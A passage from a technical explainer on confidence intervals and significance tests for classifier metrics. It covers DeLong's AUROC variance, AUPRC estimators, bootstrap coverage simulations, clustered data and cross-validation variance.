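The shares are called placement values, and the mean of either list is the AUROC. The variance of the positives' list estimates Q₂ − θ², and the variance of the negatives' list estimates Q₁ − θ². DeLong's method therefore estimates Q₁ and Q₂ from the data instead of assuming exponential score distributions, as the shortcut does.

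Suppose a test set has 5 positives and 100 negatives, and the positives rank 1st, 2nd, 4th, 7th and 20th. The top two rank above every negative, so their placement values are 1. The positive in 4th place has one negative above it (0.99), the one in 7th place has three (0.97) and the one in 20th place has fifteen (0.85). The mean is 0.962.

The sample variance of these five values is 0.00407, which contributes 0.00407/5 = 0.00081 to the squared standard error. The values for the negatives have a larger variance, 0.0103, but there are 100 of them, so they contribute only 0.0001. The standard error is √0.00092, or 0.030.

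That estimate depends heavily on the positive in 20th place, which accounts for 77% of the squared deviations among the positives. If it had ranked 10th, the AUROC would have been 0.982 and the standard error 0.013. The Hanley–McNeil shortcut gives a standard error of 0.060 for the original ranking. With only five positives, neither standard error for that ranking is very reliable.

DeLong's estimate can also be biased in small samples, but this is a smaller problem. *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance* (2024) gives a formula for the bias, which can be positive or negative when there are ties. Without ties, the estimate is never too small on average, and at an AUROC of 0.962 with 5 positives and 100 negatives, the bias is at most 0.00007, about 8% of the estimated variance.

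### Two models on the same cases

When two models score the same cases, their AUROCs tend to rise and fall together, as their accuracies do.

DeLong's method handles this by working with differences. For each case, the analyst subtracts the placement value under model B from the one under model A, then applies steps 3 and 4 to the differences. A hard positive with placement values of 0.60 under A and 0.58 under B might lower both AUROCs and add to the standard error of each, but its difference is only 0.02. Dividing the gap between the AUROCs by its standard error gives a z-value, which the analyst compares with 1.96 as in McNemar's test.

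The original paper describes the same calculation through a covariance matrix, which extends to three or more models. In the case of two models it reduces to

SE(gap)² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B

where r is the correlation between the two AUROCs over repeated test sets. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), a follow-up to Hanley and McNeil's paper, has a table for finding r from the correlations between the models' scores.

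On a test set of 100 positives and 100 negatives, AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.88 have standard errors of 0.028 and 0.025. If the correlation r between the two estimates is 0.6, the standard error of the gap is 0.024. Leaving out the correlation would give 0.037, and MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves* warns that this omission makes the test too conservative. Even with the correlation included, the z-value is only 1.3. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.03 at this correlation would take about 480 positives and 480 negatives.

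The same difference in AUROC is easier to detect between good models than between mediocre ones. Hanley and McNeil calculated that, with separate samples and a one-sided test, distinguishing AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.90 with 80% power takes 110 positives and 110 negatives per model, while distinguishing 0.70 and 0.80 takes 158 of each.

### Where the bell curve fails

The usual interval is the AUROC plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the five positives above, this runs from 0.903 to 1.021, even though the AUROC cannot exceed 1. If all five had ranked above every negative, each placement value would be 1, so the estimated standard error would be zero and the interval would have no width. The Wald interval for accuracy fails in the same way after 50 correct answers out of 50.

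Symmetric intervals can be unreliable when AUROC is near 1, because estimates can fall a long way below the true value but only a little way above it. Hanley and McNeil suggest a check that multiplies the equivalent number of independent pairs, θ(1 − θ)/SE², by 1 − θ to get the expected number of misordered pairs. The symmetric interval is suspect if the result is below 5. Their CT example is equivalent to about 100 pairs with 10 misordered, so the symmetric interval (84.5% to 96.5%) is close to the exact one (82.4% to 95.1%). The example with five positives is equivalent to 40 pairs with 1.5 misordered, so its symmetric interval is suspect.

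A common remedy is to compute the interval for the logit, ln(θ/(1 − θ)), which has no upper or lower limit, and then convert the endpoints back to AUROCs. In the example, the interval becomes 0.833 to 0.992. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) reports coverage close to 95% for DeLong's standard error with this transformation, with as few as 63 cases in total.

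But the total can mislead when positives are rare. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), a credit-scoring study where the positives are borrowers who default, found that the symmetric interval covered the true AUROC less than 95% of the time when there were 15 or fewer defaulters. The logit does not help with a perfect ranking either, because the logit of 1 is infinite.

### How many events a validation study needs

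Medical researchers call positive cases "events" and the AUROC of a risk model its "c statistic". For years they relied on rules of thumb to choose test-set sizes. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes from a large dataset. Their paper, *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Steyerberg, cited in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, suggested at least 100 events and 100 non-events, and preferably more than 250 of each.

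Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, treat such rules as a starting point only. They recommend that researchers decide how narrow the confidence interval should be, guess the prevalence and the c statistic from earlier studies, and solve for the sample size. For the c statistic they use Newcombe's formula. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, write it as

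SE = √( C(1 − C) × [ 1 + (N/2 − 1)(1 − C)/(2 − C) + (N/2 − 1)C/(1 + C) ] / (N²φ(1 − φ)) )

where C is the c statistic, N is now the total number of patients and φ is the prevalence. Free software called pmvalsampsize does the calculation.

Riley and colleagues work through the example of a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. They expected a prevalence of 43% and a c statistic of 0.77, and wanted a 95% interval no wider than 0.1. This requires 347 patients, 149 of them with events. The old minimum of 100 events would require 233 patients and give an interval about 0.12 wide.

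The number of events needed for a given target width depends on the prevalence and the c statistic. At a prevalence of 5% and the same c statistic, the formula requires about 1,780 patients but only 89 events, because each event is compared with far more non-events. With a c statistic of 0.85, the requirement falls to about 61 events among 1,220 patients.

AUROC is seldom the measure that needs the largest sample in such a study. Riley and colleagues also want a precise estimate of calibration, meaning how well the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. In the covid-19 example, that required 949 patients and 408 events. They also simulated 100 validation studies of 100 patients each, using a perfectly calibrated model. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100%.

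*Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) derived simpler formulas by assuming that the model's scores are normally distributed. Riley and colleagues' approach is in current use. For example, *External validation of dementia risk prediction models in the EPIC-Norfolk cohort* used pmvalsampsize to check whether its samples were large enough.

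### AUPRC changes with prevalence

The AUPRC has no equivalent of the Hanley–McNeil formula. One difficulty, as the ten-case example showed earlier, is that its true value depends on the prevalence as well as on the classifier. If π is the prevalence, R the recall and F the false positive rate at some threshold, then

precision = πR / ( πR + (1 − π)F )

The ROC curve depends only on recall (R) and the false positive rate (F), but precision also depends on the share of positives in the test set. Random variation in that share therefore shifts the expected AUPRC but not the expected AUROC. If a team draws 200 cases at random from a population with 10% prevalence, the number of positives will usually fall between 12 and 28. At a threshold with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, going from 12 to 28 positives would raise the expected precision from about 51% to 72%.

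Prevalence also determines the lowest possible AUPRC. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space* (2012) shows that some combinations of precision and recall are impossible on a given dataset. A classifier that ranks every negative above every positive has an AUROC of 0, but its precision still reaches the prevalence at the end of the list. Integrating the formula above with F = 1 gives its AUPRC, which is 0.31 when half the cases are positive and 0.05 when a tenth are. An AUPRC therefore means little without the prevalence, and AUPRCs from test sets with different prevalences are not comparable.

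One proposed alternative to AUPRC is the area under the "precision-recall-gain" curve, which rescales precision and recall so that the prevalence becomes zero. *meval* (2025), a model evaluation toolbox, includes this measure but warns that it is often undefined for small, unbalanced samples. The curve has to start where recall equals the prevalence. With 5 positives among 105 cases, the prevalence is 4.8%, but recall jumps from 0 to 20% at the first positive in the ranking, so the curve has no starting point.

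### Several estimates from one ranking

The points on an ROC curve can be joined with straight lines, because tossing a coin for each case to decide which of two thresholds to apply gives, on average, a result halfway along the line between them. On a precision-recall curve, the same method gives a curved path that usually lies below the straight line.

Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, show how to find the path between two points on a precision-recall curve. Suppose one threshold gives 5 true positives and 5 false positives, and the next available one gives 10 and 30. Between them, each extra true positive comes with 5 more false positives. At 8 true positives there are 20 false positives, so precision is 8/28, or 0.29. A straight line between the two points would give 0.35.

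The error grows when the points are far apart. In their most extreme example, a dataset has 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, and the only known point has a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1. Correct interpolation gives an area of 0.031, while a straight line to the end of the curve gives 0.50.

Average precision avoids interpolation, and *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) derives it as the area under the precision-recall curve. *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve* (Boyd, Eng and Page) compares eight estimators. Some differ in how they treat the curve's vertical drops, which occur when a run of negatives lowers precision while recall stays the same. The upper trapezoid method ignores the drops by joining their tops, while the lower trapezoid method starts each line from the bottom of a drop.

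These choices matter for the ranking used earlier, which has five positives in places 1, 2, 4, 7 and 20. The precisions at the positives are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/7 and 5/20, and their average is 0.71. The right-hand column of the table shows the results if the sample contains one more negative and the model ranks it first.

| Measure | Original ranking | One more negative, ranked first |
|---|---|---|
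| AUPRC, upper trapezoid | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| AUPRC, average precision | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| AUPRC, Davis–Goadrich interpolation | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| AUPRC, lower trapezoid | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.962 | 0.952 |

Two teams with identical predictions could therefore report AUPRCs of 0.69 and 0.79 because they used different software. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) found such disagreements in practice in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*. A published AUPRC needs a note on how it was computed.

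### Why a single case can move the AUPRC so far

The extra negative creates five more misordered pairs out of 505, so AUROC falls by one point, while average precision falls by 21 points. The extra negative pushes every positive down one place, and the precisions become 1/2, 2/3, 3/5, 4/8 and 5/21. The top two positives account for 78% of the drop in average precision. If the extra negative had ranked 15th, it would have affected only the last positive and lowered average precision by 0.002.

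Boyd and colleagues identify a major difficulty in estimating the precision-recall curve: precision is unstable near the top of the ranking, where a single case determines whether the curve starts at 1 or 0. AUPRC also has no simple variance formula, because the precision at each positive depends on every case ranked above it, of both classes, whereas a pair's contribution to AUROC depends only on the two cases in it. When a team uses AUPRC to choose between models, a few top-ranked cases can determine which model it picks.

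Average precision is also biased upward in small samples. For example, a model with random scores has a true AUPRC equal to the prevalence. Suppose a test set has one positive among 100 cases. If the positive ranks kth, average precision is 1/k. All ranks are equally likely, so the expected average precision is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100)/100, or 0.052, about five times the prevalence of 0.01. The bias arises because ranks near the top raise the average by more than ranks near the bottom lower it.

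The bias shrinks as the number of positives grows. For random scores with 5 positives and 100 negatives, the expected average precision is 0.086 against a prevalence of 0.048. With 50 positives and 1,000 negatives, which is the same prevalence, it is 0.054. AUROC has no such bias, because its expected value for random scores is 0.5 at any sample size.

Boyd and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with useful models and 10% prevalence. With 10 positives, most estimators were too high, and with more data most converged to the true AUPRC. One exception, which picks the best thresholds on the test set by drawing the outer boundary of the ROC curve, was still too high at 10,000 cases. Davis and Goadrich had warned against this use of test data and advised choosing the thresholds on a separate tuning set. Another, which assumes bell-shaped scores, converged to a wrong value when the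 scores had a different shape. Boyd and colleagues recommend average precision, the lower trapezoid, or a version of the Davis–Goadrich interpolation that uses the median precision at each level of recall.

For the standard error, they suggest borrowing the formula for a proportion, with the number of positives as the sample size:

SE(AUPRC) ≈ √( AUPRC × (1 − AUPRC) / n₁ )

Simulations support the formula, but nobody has derived it from the variance of average precision. In the example it gives a standard error of 0.20, and an interval computed on the logit scale runs from 0.26 to 0.95. With this formula, estimating an AUPRC of 0.5 with an interval 0.1 wide takes roughly 384 positives. At a prevalence of 5%, that means about 7,700 cases, compared with 1,220 for an AUROC of 0.85 with an interval of the same width.

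## Simulations that test bootstrap and formula-based intervals

The bootstrap can produce an interval for any metric that a computer can calculate, including F1 and the AUPRC, for which the available formulas are approximate. It uses the test set as a stand-in for the population. A team that could draw thousands of new test sets would see directly how much its score varies. Since it has only one, it draws new sets from that one:

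1. Draw n cases at random from the n test cases, putting each one back before the next draw. Some cases will appear more than once in this resample, and about 37% will not appear at all.
2. Compute the metric on the resample.
3. Repeat both steps many times, typically 1,000 to 10,000.
4. Sort the results and take the middle 95% of them as the interval.

The model stays the same throughout, so the interval describes the performance of that fixed model. Some bootstraps also retrain the model on each resample, as Bouthillier and colleagues did, to learn about the training procedure. The calculation is fast without retraining, and André and colleagues needed at most a few seconds for 9,999 resamples of a typical medical test set.

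For accuracy, we can work out the bootstrap result by hand. If a model got 90 of 100 cases right, each draw has a 90% chance of picking a correct answer, so the number of correct answers in a resample follows a binomial distribution. The standard deviation of the resampled accuracies is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 points, which is exactly the Wald standard error. The bootstrap also fails where the Wald interval fails, such as when a model gets 50 out of 50 right. Every resample is then perfect too, and both intervals have zero width.

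### Percentile, basic and BCa intervals

Step 4 gives the percentile interval. For 90 correct answers out of 100, it runs from 84% to 95%.

The basic interval uses the same resamples but assumes that the original score varies around the true accuracy as the resampled scores vary around the original score. In the example, 95% of the resampled scores lie between 6 points below the original score of 90% and 5 points above it. Under the assumption, the original score is at most 6 points below the true accuracy and at most 5 points above it, so the true accuracy lies between 85% and 96%. The assumption fails because the variation depends on the true accuracy. Scores vary more for a model with a true accuracy of 84% than for one at 96%, so the interval should extend further below the score than above it, as the Wilson interval does, but the basic interval extends further above.

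The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) interval also takes two percentiles of the resampled scores, but it adjusts which two. One adjustment depends on the share of resamples that score below the original test set, which would be half if resampling introduced no bias. The other depends on how fast the standard error changes with the true value, which the method estimates by leaving out each test case in turn and recomputing the metric. In the example, the lower limit moves from the 2.5% point to the 1.2% point, and the upper limit from the 97.5% point to the 95.8% point.

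| Correct | Percentile | Basic | BCa | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 84% to 95% | 85% to 96% | 83% to 95% | 82.6% to 94.5% |
| 6 of 8 | 37.5% to 100% | 50% to 112.5% | 37.5% to 100% | 40.9% to 92.9% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% to 100% | 100% to 100% | undefined | 92.9% to 100% |

The middle row again shows the specificity of the cocaine test. One resample in ten contains only correct answers, so the percentile interval extends to 100%, even though the classifier's two mistakes rule out a true specificity of 100%.

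### Resampling by class and in pairs

When positives are rare, the number of positives varies a lot between resamples. The ranking used earlier had 5 positives among 105 cases. Nearly all of its resamples have between 1 and 10 positives, and about 0.6% have none, which leaves AUROC and recall undefined. A stratified bootstrap avoids this by resampling the positives and negatives separately, so every resample has 5 positives and 100 negatives. Boyd and colleagues recommend it for the AUPRC because it keeps the prevalence constant.

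A stratified bootstrap suits a test set whose makers fixed the number of positives in advance. If they drew cases at random instead, the number of positives would vary between samples, adding variation in the AUPRC that stratification leaves out.

To compare two models on the same cases, a team draws one resample, scores both models on it and records the gap. Repeating this gives an interval for the gap that accounts for the pairing. For accuracy, the standard deviation of the resampled gaps equals the paired standard error derived earlier, which was 1.3 points in the 500-case example. Resampling has the advantage of also working for a gap in F1, AUPRC or any other metric.

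*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) combines pairing and stratification to compare successive versions of language models on one set of questions. It draws 10,000 resamples and underlines a version's result when the one-sided 95% interval for its gap to the best version contains zero. Every resample preserves the number of questions each version got right and wrong, so the intervals describe the gap in the metric with each version's accuracy held constant.

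### How simulations measure coverage

To measure coverage, researchers simulate a population, draw thousands of test sets from it, compute an interval from each, and count how many intervals contain the true value.

A simulation needs many repetitions to detect small differences in coverage between methods. If a method's true coverage is 95%, its estimated coverage will usually fall between 93.6% and 96.4% with 1,000 repetitions, and between 94.6% and 95.4% with 10,000. A difference of half a percentage point between two methods may therefore be noise in a simulation with 1,000 repetitions.

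Researchers can simulate accuracy by drawing each prediction as correct or incorrect with a fixed probability, but for AUROC and AUPRC they must simulate scores and decide how those scores are distributed.

### Nineteen models on twelve medical tasks

André and colleagues built their populations from real model outputs. They paired each of 19 trained models with each of 12 classification tasks, whose data included X-rays, CT scans, skin photographs and ultrasound images, and treated each of the 228 pairs as a separate case study. The tasks had two to six classes.

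For each combination they checked whether the model's raw outputs followed a standard distribution such as the normal, and none fitted adequately. They then used kernel density estimation, which spreads each observed output into a small bump and adds up the bumps to get a smooth distribution. They treated this distribution as the population and drew 10,000 test sets from it at each size from 10 to 250 cases, plus, for some metrics, 3,500 test sets at sizes of 500 and more.

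With only 10 cases, the Wilson interval for accuracy had a median coverage close to 95%, compared with 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for BCa. With about 25 cases or more, the differences were too small to matter. The Wald interval performed poorly, and the Clopper–Pearson interval covered more than 95%, as its guarantee implies. Test sets of 10 cases were not useful even when coverage was good, because a typical interval was about 50 percentage points wide.

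The basic bootstrap was usually the worst of the three bootstrap methods because its intervals were off-centre. The percentile bootstrap was reliable across the widest range of settings. BCa had better coverage for AUROC and F1 in small samples, but it failed badly for medians, where its coverage fell as the sample grew. BCa is the default in SciPy, a widely used Python library, and André and colleagues warn against accepting that default without checking that it suits the metric.

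How many cases a study needs depends on the metric:

| Goal | Metric | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of about 94% | Accuracy | about 50 |
| Coverage of about 94% | Balanced accuracy | about 150 |
| Interval 10 points wide | Typical classification metric | about 250 |
| Interval 5 points wide | Balanced accuracy | about 1,000 |
| Interval 5 points wide | AUROC | more than 1,000 |

These are medians or typical values, and results varied widely across combinations of model and task. The figure of 250 agrees with the formula for accuracy, which gives a width of 10 points for a model that is right 80% of the time.

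Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. In the earlier example with 50 positives and 450 negatives, the standard error was 1.1 points for accuracy and would be 2.9 points for balanced accuracy, nearly all of it from the 50 positives.

Class imbalance was also behind most of the failures. With the percentile bootstrap and test sets of 50 cases, a few combinations of model and task had far lower coverage than the rest. For accuracy, all of these came from imbalanced datasets, and for balanced accuracy 18 of 23 did. If a class makes up 4% of the population, a test set of 50 has two such cases on average and none 13% of the time. When it has two and the model gets both right, recall for that class is 100% in every resample that contains it, so the bootstrap doesn't account for the possibility that the true recall is 70%.

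Bootstrap and formula-based estimates tend to agree on large samples. NIST, the US standards institute, compared the two for the standard error of AUROC, using several matching algorithms on large datasets, and found only small differences (NIST, 2010). *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) tests newer formula-based intervals, which combine labelled cases with a model's predictions for unlabelled ones. In simulations with sample sizes of 1,000 and 10,000, the intervals' coverage was close to the intended level for sensitivity, the false positive rate and AUROC. These samples are much larger than those on which the older methods have trouble.

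### High scores on few cases

Anglin studied test sets for text classification, where the category of interest is often rare and language models often score above 90%, a combination that is hard for the bootstrap. Anglin simulated proportions such as recall, with true values from 50% to 95% and 10 to 250 relevant cases (for recall, the positives).

The Wald interval and the percentile bootstrap were the least accurate methods. When the true value was 95% and there were 20 cases, both intervals contained it 66% of the time. With 10 cases, the Wald interval contained it 40% of the time and the percentile bootstrap 38%. Almost all of the misses came from perfect scores, which produce intervals of zero width. A model with 95% recall finds all of 20 positives 36% of the time and all of 10 positives 60% of the time.

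These figures are much worse than the 91% that André and colleagues report for the percentile bootstrap at 10 cases, but the two results are compatible. Their figure is a median over tasks of varying difficulty, and a classifier with a true accuracy of 80% gets all 10 cases right in only 11% of samples. The coverage of a bootstrap interval therefore depends on the true accuracy, which is what the team is trying to estimate, and the intervals are least reliable for good classifiers.

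Anglin's remedy, based on the idea behind the Agresti–Coull interval, is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data before resampling, then take percentiles as usual. With 50 correct answers out of 50, this pseudo-count bootstrap draws from 51 correct answers and one error, giving an interval of 94.2% to 100%. In the simulations, its coverage was at least 95% for every true value and sample size shown. Adding two of each overcorrected, so many of the misses came from upper limits that were too low.

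For proportions, Anglin still recommends the Agresti–Coull interval, which is just as reliable as the pseudo-count bootstrap and needs no resampling. The pseudo-count bootstrap is more useful for F1, where the analyst adds one imaginary case to each cell of the confusion matrix. In the earlier example with 40 true positives, 20 false positives and 10 false negatives, this lowers F1 only from 72.7% to 71.9%, but it has a large effect on small samples.

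The F1 simulations used a prevalence of 10%, true precision and recall between 50% and 95%, and samples of 30 to 500 texts. The ordinary percentile bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage with 100 texts or fewer, and often fell short of 95% with 100 to 300. The pseudo-count version almost always had 95% coverage. A sample of 30 texts has only about three positives, so the version's imaginary cases pull precision and recall strongly towards 50%. This works well when the true values are 50% or higher, but Anglin did not test it on classifiers with lower precision or recall.

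A team that expects a recall of 90% and wants an Agresti–Coull interval that extends no more than 5 points on either side needs 145 positive texts. At a prevalence of 10%, it would have to label about 1,450 texts to find them.

### Intervals for the AUPRC

Boyd and colleagues found similar problems with bootstrap intervals for the AUPRC in 2013. They drew scores for positives and negatives from three pairs of distributions (two normal curves, two skewed curves between 0 and 1, and two partly overlapping flat ones) and calculated the true AUPRC for each pair. They simulated 10,000 test sets of each size, with a prevalence of 10%, and computed intervals by four methods: a stratified percentile bootstrap, cross-validation, and two versions of the formula for a proportion, one applied to the AUPRC itself and one to its logit.

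The intervals from both formulas consistently covered the true value at least 95% of the time, but were somewhat wider than necessary. Bootstrap intervals covered it less often, approaching 95% only as the test set grew. Cross-validation had even lower coverage, below 75% in a few settings.

The bootstrap intervals were slightly too narrow and were shifted upward. Average precision tends to be too high in small samples, and a resample behaves like a smaller sample because it repeats some cases and omits others, so the bootstrap adds a second upward bias to the one already in the score. Boyd and colleagues estimate that resampling reduces the effective sample size by a factor of about 1.5. They suggest that the intervals were too narrow because there were so few positives to resample.

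André and colleagues found that when average precision was computed separately for each class and then averaged, the percentile and BCa intervals approached 95% coverage very slowly. This was the only one of their 54 comparisons in which the basic interval did better than both. The upward bias may explain that result, since the basic interval flips the resampled scores around the original score and so moves the interval back down. But they point out that pooling the classes before computing average precision should then have produced the same pattern, and it did not.

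For a test set with few positives, the logit formula is therefore the safer choice.

### When one person supplies many cases

An ordinary bootstrap treats every case as an independent draw. If several cases come from one person, the resamples vary too little, because they nearly always include some cases from almost everyone in the test set, whereas a new test set would contain different people.

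One standard correction, the cluster bootstrap, draws people with replacement and keeps all the cases of each person it draws. The other, the hierarchical bootstrap, draws people in the same way, then draws with replacement from each person's cases.

In *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023) tested bootstrap and formula-based intervals for AUROC. They started from a blood test for a pig virus, with 364 samples from 72 animals, and estimated how much of the variation in the results came from differences between animals. They then simulated 2,000 datasets for each of several settings, with 100 animals and six measurements per animal. The table shows results for the larger of their two effect sizes, in a design where each animal was either always or never infected.

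| Share of variation between animals | Ordinary bootstrap | Cluster | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 93.6% | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| 45% (as in the real data) | 75.1% | 93.7% | 95.2% |
| 98% | 55.2% | 94.3% | 94.6% |

The ordinary bootstrap, which the popular ROC analysis package pROC uses, gave intervals less than half as wide as the cluster bootstrap's in the worst case. The hierarchical bootstrap's intervals were too wide when the animals barely differed, because it counts the random variation among each animal's measurements twice, once in the differences between the animals' averages and again when it redraws the measurements. When this variation makes up almost all of the total, the variance roughly doubles and the interval should be about 40% wider. In the simulation it was 34% wider.

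A single dataset would not have revealed the problem. On the real pig data, the ordinary and cluster intervals for AUROC had nearly the same width, 0.042 and 0.041.

Anglin ran a similar test for texts, with between 5 and 50 authors and a classifier whose accuracy averaged 90% but varied by author. The correlation between texts by the same author was about 0.1. With about 30 texts per author, the unadjusted Agresti–Coull interval covered the true value only about 65% of the time. Dividing the number of texts by the design effect raised coverage to 93.0% for 20 authors. Also replacing the multiplier 1.96 with the larger value from the t distribution, 2.09 for 20 authors, raised it to 94.7%. The larger multiplier allows for the uncertainty in estimating how much authors differ from only 20 of them.

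With 20 authors, the hierarchical bootstrap also reached 94.7%, but the cluster bootstrap reached only 91.7% (both with pseudo-counts). The cluster bootstrap was adequate when authors contributed about three texts each, so Anglin recommends it for small groups and the adjusted formula or the hierarchical bootstrap for larger ones. Each figure comes from 1,000 simulated samples, so the gap between 93.0% and 94.7% is not much larger than the simulation error.

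Adding more authors narrows the interval more than adding more texts from each author. With 400 texts in total and the same correlation, an interval around 90% extends about 4 points on either side when each author supplies 10 texts, and about 9 points when each supplies 50.

### Where simulated populations differ from real ones

The true value in a simulation applies only to the population that the researchers built. Boyd and colleagues chose three score distributions because they looked representative, but a real classifier may match none of them. André and colleagues built more realistic populations, and their conclusions held when they changed the smoothing method in three ways. But each population is a smoothed copy of one finite dataset, so if a rare kind of tumour was missing from the original images, it is missing from all 10,000 simulated test sets. André and colleagues acknowledge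 that they measured coverage against a "model-based surrogate" for the real population.

The simulated cases also have correct labels and come from exactly the population of interest, so the measured coverage does not account for mislabelled cases or a hospital with different patients.

Coverage depends on the metric's true value, which a team with real data does not know. A team that observes 100% recall on 20 cases therefore cannot look up its interval's coverage. It can only choose a method that performs well across the plausible values, which is a reason to prefer the Wilson or Agresti–Coull interval to a bootstrap that works well for mediocre classifiers but badly for good ones.

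### Significance tests across bootstrap resamples

Engelmann and Bernabeu (2025), in *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model*, compared three models that convert photographs of the retina into numerical features for diagnosing disease. For each diagnostic task, they drew 100 resamples of the test images and computed every model's AUROC on each. They then compared the two best models by applying a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences within independent pairs centre on zero, to their 100 pairs of AUROCs. They counted a p-value below 0.05 as a win. On the main set of tasks, their own model won 36 times, and its rivals won 11 and 7 times.

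The 100 pairs all come from the same test images, so they are not independent evidence. Drawing more resamples gives a more precise estimate of the centre of the resampled gaps, which is close to the gap the team already observed. That gap is almost never exactly zero, so with enough resamples the test will nearly always find a "significant" difference.

Suppose two models have AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.85 on a test set with 100 positives and 100 negatives, and the standard error of the gap is 0.025. The gap is 0.4 standard errors, which is no evidence of a real difference. The table shows the p-value each test would typically give.

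| Resamples | Wilcoxon test across resamples | Valid bootstrap test |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻³¹ | 0.69 |

The analyst chooses the number of resamples and so can make the Wilcoxon p-value as small as they like. With 100 resamples, any gap larger than about 0.2 standard errors counts as significant. Two equally good models would show a gap that large about 84% of the time, so the false alarm rate is far above the intended 5%.

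*Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019) describes a valid bootstrap test. The analyst computes the gap between the models on each resample, then subtracts the mean gap from each one so that the gaps centre on zero, as they would if the models were equally good. The p-value is the share of shifted gaps at least as large as the observed gap, in either direction. More resamples make the p-value more precise without making it smaller. Estimating a p-value p with a relative error of ε takes (1 − p)/(ε²p) resamples. For a 10% error, that means 1,900 resamples when p is 0.05 and about 100,000 when p is 0.001.

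Engelmann and Bernabeu left out confidence intervals because the models' AUROCs rise and fall together, and they thought readers would misinterpret overlapping intervals. They are right about the overlap, but a paired interval for the difference in AUROC would have solved the problem. They also argue that one model is better if it scores higher on all or nearly all of the resamples. That is a reasonable criterion, but the Wilcoxon test doesn't apply it. In the example above, the better-scoring model leads on only about 66% of resamples, and the test still gives p = 0.0002. Some of the 36 wins may reflect real differences, but the published p-values are not enough to tell which.

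The same error is common in cross-validation, where the repetitions reuse the same data. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* that the false alarm rate of tests that make this error rises towards 100% as the number of repetitions grows.

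## Cross-validation: the proof, the simulations and the measured error

A team with 100 labelled cases can hardly spare a separate test set. If it holds back 20 cases and the model's true accuracy is 80%, the standard error of the score is 8.9 points. Holding back more would leave too few cases for training. Cross-validation gets a test result from every case without scoring any model on its own training data. The k-fold version has four steps:

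1. Divide the cases at random into k groups of equal size, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside, train a model on the rest, and score it on that fold.
3. Repeat step 2 until each fold has served once as the test set.
4. Average the k scores.

With 100 cases and 5 folds, each of the five models trains on 80 cases, as in the holdout, but the team now has 100 test results instead of 20. If those results were independent, the standard error would fall from 8.9 points to 4.0. They are not, so it usually falls by less.

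Stratified cross-validation gives every fold the same share of positives, which matters when positives are rare. If 5 of 105 cases are positive, a random division into five folds leaves at least one fold without a positive about 96% of the time, and AUROC is undefined in that fold. Repeated cross-validation reruns the procedure with new random folds and averages the results. Leave-one-out cross-validation uses one fold per case, so 100 cases require 100 models, each trained on 99 cases.

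Afterwards the team usually discards these models and trains a final one on all the data. The cross-validation score therefore comes from models trained on fewer cases, which tend to be slightly worse. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated logistic regression on 100 cases with 20 input variables. The 10-fold estimate of the error rate averaged 30.4%, while models trained on all 100 cases had a true error rate of 28.7%.

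### Three unknowns and no unbiased estimate

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, attribute the dependence between test results to each case affecting the score in two ways, through its own test result and through the models it helps to train. Suppose a few patients have atypical tumours. The models will probably misclassify them, and training on them may also cause errors on patients in other folds. With 5 folds, any two training sets share three quarters of their cases, so these patients can lower several fold scores at once.

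In 2004 Bengio and Grandvalet showed that three numbers determine the variance of the score, as Bates and colleagues explain. Score each case 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Then a₁ is the variance of a single result, a₂ is the covariance of two results in the same fold, which depend on the same model, and a₃ is the covariance of two results in different folds. With n cases,

Variance = a₁/n + a₂ × (n/k − 1)/n + a₃ × (n − n/k)/n

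For 100 cases and 5 folds, the variance of the cross-validation estimate is 0.01a₁ + 0.19a₂ + 0.80a₃. The covariances a₂ and a₃ have much larger weights than a₁, so even tiny covariances matter. At an accuracy of 80%, a₁ is 0.16. If a₂ and a₃ are both 0.002, which is a correlation of about 1%, the standard error rises from 4.0 to 6.0 points.

The team cannot estimate the three numbers from one run of cross-validation. They can compute the average squared result, the average product of two results from the same fold, and the average product of two results from different folds. If μ is the true error rate, the expected values of these averages are a₁ + μ², a₂ + μ² and a₃ + μ². The weights in the formula above add up to 1, so combining the averages with those weights would give a variance estimate that is too large by μ² on average. To remove μ², the team would need two independent results,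 whose product averages μ², and cross-validation does not supply any. Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem rules out more complicated formulas as well.

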